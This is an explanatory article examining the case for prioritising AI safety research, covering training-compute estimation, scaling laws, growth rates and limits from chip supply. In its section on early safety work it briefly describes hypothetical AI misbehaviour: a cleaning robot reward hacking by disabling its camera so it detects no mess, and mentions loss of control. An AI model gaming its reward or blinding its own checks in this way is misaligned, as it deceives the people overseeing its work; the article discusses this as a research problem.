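# AI capability trends and the case for making AI safety research a priority

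## What the case claims and what it needs to show

The case for making AI safety research a priority starts with measurements of how fast AI is advancing and ends with advice about where researchers, money and computer chips should go. Scientists have made this case in journals, and the heads of leading AI companies have signed a one-sentence statement of part of it. The steps that connect the measurements to the advice get less attention than either, and they are the most open to criticism.

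### Models, training and safety research

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a computer program and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older AI systems did a single job. A frontier model is a network of simple calculating units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are called parameters. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and programmers don't set them by hand.

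Training sets a model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. By late 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and building a leading system from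 scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference compute is the further computation needed each time someone uses the finished model. Using more of it has become a second way to increase capability. A "reasoning" model, for example, generates intermediate working before it answers, which improves its performance on hard mathematics and science problems. Developers also build AI agents by connecting models to web browsers, memory and other tools, so that they can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

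AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or goals their developers did not intend. It includes testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and studying a model's internal workings to learn why it gave a particular answer. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Much work is on the border between the two, and authors draw that border in different places, so counts of safety research depend on the definition used.

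### Six premises

The full argument starts from the premise that the inputs to AI (computing power, money, data and algorithmic efficiency) are growing fast. If that growth had stopped last year, the dangers of existing models would remain and might still be worth studying, but there would be much less reason to hurry.

The case then needs to show that rising inputs, such as compute, produce capability that matters outside a test. A reader can accept every figure about chips and still doubt this premise.

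The next premise is that deployment increases the number of people a model can harm. A model that stays in a laboratory affects few people, but if hundreds of millions consult it, or it helps run payments and power networks, a failure can affect everyone who relies on it at once. The argument depends less on this premise than on the others, because a single group can cause some harms alone, for example with a model that can help design a pathogen.

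The case depends mainly on two claims, that risks grow with capability and that ordinary product work does not remove them. Without these claims, the capability trends support enthusiasm about AI as much as worry. Firms already have reason to fix a model that books the wrong flight, because the customer complains. If every serious risk were like that, firms would fund the fixes out of self-interest, and safety research would not need special priority. The case therefore requires risks that customers do not see or would not pay to prevent, such as harm to third parties, very rare failures, or behaviour that looks correct to the person checking it. It also requires those risks to get worse as models improve. This needs to be tested by experiment, since a more capable model may also be better at following instructions.

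The premise about neglect is that researchers are doing little safety work relative to the need. That need is hard to define because it depends on how difficult the problems are. A small share of AI research could be enough if they are easy, while even a large share could be wasted if they are hopeless. If the field already has all the people it can use, another million dollars would achieve very little. The premise therefore also assumes that extra effort would produce findings.

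The final premise is that research done now is worth more than research done later. The reason to start now is serial research time, the part of a project that extra staff cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. The reason to wait is that later researchers will be able to study the systems that pose the danger, with better tools and perhaps with AI doing much of the labour. If the timing premise is false, the sensible response to fast progress may be to save the money and spend it in a few years.

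If each of the six premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. This calculation is useful but limited, because the premises are not independent (for instance, fast growth in capability makes wide deployment more likely) and not every conclusion needs all six. A precaution against a very large harm can also be justified when the chance of that harm is well below 50%.

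### Three conclusions that need different support

The mildest conclusion is that safety research deserves more resources. It depends on the premises about risk and neglect, and could hold even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A separate conclusion is that the research should happen soon, which depends on the growth trends and the premise about timing.

The strongest conclusion is that safety research should come before other uses of the same people, money and chips. Trends in AI cannot establish this alone, because the conclusion compares safety research with those other uses and the trends describe only one side of the comparison. A good machine-learning researcher could instead work on medical uses of AI, on the discrimination that present systems cause, or on writing technical rules for a regulator. Someone could consistently believe that safety research is urgent and underfunded and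 still rank one of these higher.

Well-known statements about AI risk often don't rank it above other dangers. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which *Affirmative safety* (2024) reproduces. It describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "alongside" puts AI level with the other two risks. The statement also doesn't mention research, which is only one way to reduce the risk.

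Faster AI progress can even be a reason to prioritise work other than safety research in the narrow sense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth in training compute of about 4.5 times a year with algorithmic progress that cuts the compute needed for the same result by about two-thirds each year. It argues that some of the resulting problems cannot wait for future AI to solve them. But much of the preparation it recommends is institutional, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries and starting on the legal status of digital beings. Someone could fully accept the urgency and fund that work instead.

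### Growth factors and doubling times

Authors give rates of growth in two forms, and comparing their claims means converting between them. If a quantity multiplies by *g* every year, then after *t* months it has multiplied by *g*<sup>*t*/12</sup>. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln *g*

In the other direction, a doubling time of *d* months means growth of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> times a year.

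| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 24.7 months | 5.4 times |
| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | about 98 times |
| 3.3 times | 7.0 months | about 390 times |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | about 3,100 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 100,000 times |

Small differences in the yearly growth factor lead to very large differences after five years, and the choice of starting date also has a large effect. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that the current trend would make it roughly 3,000 times larger by then. Both figures fit a rate of fivefold growth per year, which gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five.

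Uncertainty about the rate matters just as much. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 1.5 to 11.8 a year between 2022 and 2024 (90% interval). That means it doubled about every 20 months at the low end of the range and every three months or slightly more at the high end.

The formula assumes steady growth and doesn't measure how much the growing quantity matters. Doubling the length of task that a model can finish is a different achievement from doubling the chips it was trained on, even when both take seven months.

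### From accidents to extreme risks

An early and influential version of the case was deliberately modest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, switch off its camera so that it no longer detects any mess, or learn about electrical sockets by touching one with a wet mop. The other two problems were how to supervise the robot when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, and how to keep it safe in a building unlike the one it trained in.

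Amodei and colleagues pointed to three trends: the promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards; more complex agents and environments; and greater autonomy. They did not list growth in compute. The three trends concern the kind of system people were building, and they bear directly on risk, because a program that recommends can do less harm than one that controls a factory. The paper has much less on the other premises. They remarked that side effects and reward hacking (scoring well by a trick the designer did not intend) had received little study, but they did not measure the shortage, and they argued for starting then mainly on the grounds that the problems were ready for experiments. They concluded only that the trends "suggest an increasing role for research on accidents", which is a weaker claim than that this research should come first.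 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the problems with real-world cases, looking for aspects of the harm that the original categories left out.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made a stronger claim, that safety in machine learning (ML, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) "should be a leading research priority". It cited the systems' growing size, new capabilities and use in high-stakes settings such as medicine and roads, but gave no growth rates for any of these. It also defined the field more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the definition covered monitoring and the wider setting in which a system operates, including cyberattacks.

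The 2021 paper is strongest on the premises that its predecessor passed over quickly. On product work, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that engineers cannot fix a trained network with a short patch, as they would ordinary software, and that competition rewards shortcuts. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose unsafe design choices, made to keep pace with rivals, led to two crashes and 346 deaths. On timing, they cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also gave the example of the internet, whose designers built it without security in mind and which is still not fully secure after decades of patches.

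These are analogies, and the one from early design decisions holds only to the extent that design choices survive from one model to the next. Developers replace frontier models far more often than anyone replaces the internet. The paper's opening argument also includes neither a count of existing safety research nor a comparison with the other priorities that a "leading" one would displace.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. It also reported that each year AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If the extra money goes on chips, these rates multiply to increase effective training compute about 10.5 times a year, which means it doubles every three and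 a half months. The paper added that technology companies had the cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger.

The *Science* paper addresses every premise, but it argues for some more strongly than others. Its argument about risk rests on two weaknesses of training. The reward signal usually fails to capture everything the developer wants, and the training data never covers every situation the system will meet. The paper argues that bigger models fix neither weakness and that safety problems are "unlikely to resolve automatically as AI systems get more capable". As evidence that safety is neglected, it cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It also asserts that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early, and compares AI with climate change, which took decades to confront. The comparison illustrates delay, but it does not show that a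 year of safety research in 2024 was worth more than a year of it in 2028.

The paper is most often cited for its call for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and colleagues described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, although at exactly a third the remainder would still be twice as large. They justified the figure by the stakes, without estimating what the last dollar would achieve or explaining why a tenth would be too little. The figure can't be compared directly with the 1–3%, which is a share of papers rather than money. They also conceded that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time. Their proposal is therefore a bet that the research will be useful, and readers have to judge separately how likely that is.

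### A statement of the evidence without the conclusion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, presents the most evidence of the four and makes the fewest recommendations. It estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. It also finds that the length of software task an AI agent can finish, at an 80% success rate, had been doubling about every seven months, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Its evidence predates December 2025, so some of these figures are already old. Its scenarios for 2030 range from no further growth in capability to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive work, and it does not say that growth will continue.

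The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes a market failure that affects product work. Much of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing business to one that does not. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" about timing. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. This dilemma is a reason to gather evidence quickly, which gives some support to research, but it is also a reason against confident early action of other kinds. The report adds that managing a loss of control over AI could take substantial advance preparation, but stresses that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is.

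The report covers the premise that safety research is neglected least thoroughly. It gives figures for spending on "resilience", society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that AI causes, which overlaps with safety research but is not the same. It describes known resilience spending as small compared with total AI investment. However, the commitments it lists include a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include AI resilience, with no breakdown of how much would go to resilience, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

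The *Science* paper and the 2026 report share several contributors, so their agreement should not count as two independent verdicts. Bengio led the paper and chaired the report, and Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang co-wrote the paper and were senior advisers to the report. But industry, civil society and a panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN also reviewed the report, which makes its more cautious wording informative.

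Its mandate excluded policy recommendations, so it draws none of the three conclusions about research. Bengio went further in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with Transformer, a news site that covers AI. He said that AI was still advancing much faster than efforts to manage its risks, and that it was therefore up to policymakers to act. That gap could justify larger research budgets, but it could equally justify stricter rules on release, or slower development while the existing research catches up.

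## Estimating model size and training compute

The premise that the inputs to AI are growing fast relies heavily on figures for training compute, most of which are estimates. Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run, so outsiders estimate it either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long the run took. Both methods need only multiplication. Anyone who quotes a compute trend should be able to use them, because one wrong input can make the estimate nearly twenty times too large.

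### Counting operations

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes through the network for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training algorithm computes how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the algorithm needs to pass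 the correction back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier tokens in the same passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) omitted this work when it used the formula to compare models of many sizes. The omitted work is small only when the passage is much shorter than twelve times the network's width (the number of values it holds for each token), so the formula undercounts the compute for training on very long documents. The 2:1 ratio between the passes has better support. Epoch AI measured the operations directly, corrected the errors of its counting software, and concluded that the ratio was very likely 2:1, at least in its own set-up.

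### Counting chip time

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the maximum number of operations a chip can do each second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Runs fall short of peak speed because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and because some work doesn't divide evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs.

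The same documentation works through the example of iGPT-L, a picture-generating model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training it took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI had to guess both the utilisation and the number format, which matters because chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer digits. OpenAI had not said which format it used, and Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit one because the model was recent and a large company had trained it.

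Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since a hardware estimate usually needs a guess about utilisation. The two methods agree closely when the information is good. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applied both to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and got about 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> from the chip time.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

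The Chinese company DeepSeek published almost every input needed to estimate size and training compute for DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model. The model is a "mixture of experts", or sparse model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses a routing step to pick a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data.

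An idle parameter does no arithmetic, so the formula needs the active parameters:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The hardware estimate starts from the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training that DeepSeek reports on Nvidia's H800, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The chip's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the run would have performed 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%, which is within Epoch AI's usual range.

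This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the 35% comes from making the two answers match. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a utilisation of 30% to 50% would have estimated between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek also did part of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. The run's utilisation was only about 17% when measured against that peak.

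The hardware estimate is better at catching large mistakes. Someone who puts all 671 billion parameters into the formula gets 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 18 times too many. To do that much computation in the reported hours, the chips would have had to run at six times their 16-bit peak or three times their 8-bit peak, which is impossible. The wrong figure would also put DeepSeek-V3's training compute above Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) and Google's Gemini Ultra (5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP). The correct figure is about a sixth of the GPT-4 estimate.

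### Why "models keep getting bigger" is weak evidence

For a few years, parameter counts were a fair guide to progress. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that the parameter counts of language models doubled every 4 to 8 months from some point between 2016 and 2018. Across all kinds of AI model, the doubling time since 2000 was 18 to 24 months.

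In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been spending too much of their compute on size. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, sets out three approaches that they used. One was to fit a formula for the model's prediction error, *L*, in terms of its parameters, *N*, and its training tokens, *D*:

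*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its dataset became. The next term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last is the error from having too little data. The values of *A*, *B*, α and β come from the fit to the 400 models.

Because the compute budget *C* is about 6*ND*, every extra parameter means fewer tokens. Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best division:

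α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

At this point, shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer reduces the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the fitted values of α and β are almost equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget, and both tokens and parameters should grow with the square root of compute. A developer with four times the compute should therefore double both the model size and the amount of data.

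The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on about four times as much data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size.

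The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can vary from 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* mentions later work in which better data lowered it. The rule also minimises error for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the finished model. Smaller models need less compute to run, so developers now often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. Training a model of the same size on twice as much data doubles the training compute.

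Sparse models make "bigger" ambiguous as well. Mistral Small 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral, has 119 billion parameters, but it uses only 4 of its 128 experts on each token, and about 6 billion parameters are active. By its total it is larger than Chinchilla, yet it does less than a tenth of the work on each token. Nor do the totals always rise. Mistral (2025) lists Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, at 675 billion parameters with 41 billion active, which is almost exactly the size of DeepSeek-V3 a year earlier. (Mistral has since replaced it with Mistral Large 4.)

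The sizes of many leading models are unpublished. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 was built on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Outsiders therefore often cannot check the claim that models keep getting bigger, and it is probably false for some important releases. Training compute is a better measure because it depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training data.

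### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI drew wide attention to compute growth in May 2018 when it reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000 times. Doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI argued from this trend that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use at once. It did not discuss whether ordinary product work would deal with the risks, or how much safety research was already under way.

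Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's rate implied about ten. Sevilla and colleagues then studied 123 notable systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022, and about every 10 months in a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015. They thought earlier studies disagreed because those studies used small samples and fitted a single trend to two different groups. Their own division is also open to question, because they chose the members of the large group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They warned that the large group's slower growth might be noise.

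AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems of 2017, have a disproportionate effect on all these trend lines because they used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. After about 2018, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of 3.3 a year with them included and 4.2 without them. OpenAI's original data ended with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, where they would steepen the trend line most.

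Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. For the much broader group of notable models of every kind since 2010, Epoch AI reports growth by a factor of 4.4 a year.

| Source | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
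|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | about 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | about 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | about 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable models since 2010 | 4.4 times | about 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

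The difference between the top and bottom rows compounds over time. Over eight years, OpenAI's rate would multiply compute by about 300 million, while Epoch AI's current rate would multiply it by about 390,000. Growth has been very fast by either estimate, but anyone still using the 3.4-month doubling time would overstate eight years of growth by a factor of about 800.

To fit such a trend, Epoch AI takes the models that ranked among the top five or ten by training compute when they were released. It plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line. Growth by a constant factor forms a straight line on this scale, and the slope gives the yearly growth factor. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI draws samples from the same list of models, allowing repeats, and refits the line to each sample. This shows how much the result depends on which models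 are on the list, but it doesn't account for an error that the estimates share, such as a utilisation figure that is too high for every recent model.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, a single line fitted to the top ten language models since June 2017 gave growth in training compute of about 10 times a year. A line with a bend in mid-2020 fitted better, and growth after the bend was 5 times a year, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 7.3. Before then, language models were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, having started with far less compute. Leaving "since 2020" out of the claim therefore changes which trend it describes.

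Epoch AI also checked the growth rate against models whose compute it had estimated. GPT-3 took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in May 2020. If compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from there, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it isn't a forecast, because the analysts already had the GPT-4 estimate.

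The growth has come from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI estimated that from 2018 on, the number of chips in a frontier run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, where contributions add up, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips. The three rates multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured for total compute over the same period, because many models have data for only some of the three. This split applies to the 4.2 figure and shouldn't be used for the fivefold growth since 2020, which comes from a different series.

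Developers can increase training compute by buying more chips, which is limited by money, or by running them for longer, which is limited by time. Epoch AI finds that training time for language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to run out around 2027, because a developer who trains for much more than nine months would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. The figure for chip speed also needs some care, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one FLOP each. A developer who moves to a less precise format can therefore perform more FLOP without a proportional gain.

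### Where the compute measure goes wrong

Estimates of training compute are getting worse for recent models, which makes the recent trend less certain. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. In September 2026, a summary page by Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by September 2026 would have been about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Perhaps nobody trained such a model, or somebody did but published too little for an estimate. The page may also have been out of date, since it listed a smaller record for the largest data centre than Epoch AI's dashboard did. The fivefold trend is well supported up to about the middle of 2025, but for 2026 it relies on very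 few estimates of closed models, and a careful advocate would say so.

Single estimates can be very uncertain. Epoch AI labels them "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes more than two years to increase by a factor of 31. Errors this large often make a comparison between two particular models unreliable, but a trend fitted to dozens of models can still be accurate if the errors point in different directions.

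When almost nothing is known about a model's training, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's test scores. It fits curves to models whose scores and compute are both known, then reads off the compute that usually goes with the model's score. These estimates can't serve as evidence that compute improves capability, because they were calculated by assuming it does. Epoch AI marks them in its database and advises leaving them out of any such analysis.

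Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5 earlier that year. Each earlier whole-number GPT model had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

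OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so the comparison depends on indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation and the peak speed used in the DeepSeek example, that gives 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Even the lower end is about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch AI compares a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with one that performs as well but costs $20 million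 to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. It warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies from test to test.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training material and spare compute for experiments, and that competition forced it to release something soon. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI expected the dip in compute to be temporary and predicted, a year before GPT-6 came out, that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

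The fivefold trend tracks the models with the most training compute, which are not always the most capable, so GPT-5 doesn't refute it. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by more than 50 over that period. Some of the models that used much more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their rivals. It would therefore be wrong to say that the best models use five times more compute each year. The trend in the largest runs also doesn't show how much additional compute improves capability.

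Estimates of training compute also usually leave out most of the work of developing a model, because they count only the final run, which produces the released model, and not the experiments before it. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. It estimates OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. Similarly, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gives as the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 excludes all earlier research and trial runs, as the company pointed out.

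Estimates that use only pre-training tokens also leave out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and the training algorithm rewards the successful ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. Discarded attempts also use compute. The omission hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that in 2025 developers were increasing this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and an estimate that ignored post-training would then be half the true total.

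Developers also use one model to help train another, and there is no agreed way to count the compute involved. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the large one. DeepSeek used another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, to help teach DeepSeek-V3 some of its reasoning, but the figure of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP doesn't include the compute used to train R1.

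## Judging whether compute growth can continue

As training compute grows, so does demand for chips, electricity, buildings and money. To test whether the trend can continue, an analyst compares how fast the largest training runs' use of each input is growing with how fast its supply is growing, and then works out when the runs would need more than the available supply. Demand can grow faster than supply for years before this happens if the runs start with a small share of the supply.

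### The world's supply of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find that change statistically significant. Any further slowdown could also be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were not yet in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July 2026.

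Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and the total computing capacity of the world's chips grows about 2.5-fold. If runs stay the same length, the largest run's share of that capacity therefore doubles every year. For illustration, if the share were 5% today, it would reach 100% in log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3, years.

A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips. If runs also lengthen 1.4 times a year, the chips per run need to grow only 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times a year. The share then grows about 1.43 times a year, and the limit is 8.4 years away. The general formula is:

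years left = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*/(*r* · *c*))

Here *s* is the starting share, *g* is the yearly growth in training compute, *r* is the growth in run length, and *c* is the growth in chip supply.

| Assumptions | Years until one run needs every chip |
|---|---|
| 5% share, compute 5 times, chips 2.5 times, constant run length | 4.3 |
| Same, but runs lengthen 1.4 times a year throughout | 8.4 |
| Same as the first row, but compute grows 4 times | 6.4 |
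| Same as the first row, but compute grows 6 times | 3.4 |
| Same as the first row, but chips grow 3 times | 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but the share starts at 2.5% | 5.3 |

Halving the starting share adds only a year. The 2.5% in the last row is the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. In practice the limit would come sooner, because other companies own or rent most of the chips and a developer also needs chips to serve its customers. If one run could use at most a quarter of the world's chips, the answer in the first row would fall from 4.3 years to 2.3.

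### How long a run can last

The 8.4-year answer requires runs to lengthen far beyond the limit of about nine months mentioned earlier. The calculation behind that limit assumes that a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date. If it starts training *T* years before that date, it gets *T* years of computing, but with chips and methods that are *T* years old by the end. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of *G* a year, the useful computation is proportional to *T*/*G*<sup>*T*</sup>, which is largest when *T* = 1/ln *G*. Epoch AI uses estimates of a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.35 for chip performance per dollar, so *G* is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months.

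Epoch AI's central estimate for reaching the limit is May 2027, but its 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stop getting longer in May 2027, the chip calculation gives about 4.6 years from October 2026, which is much closer to 4.3 than to 8.4.

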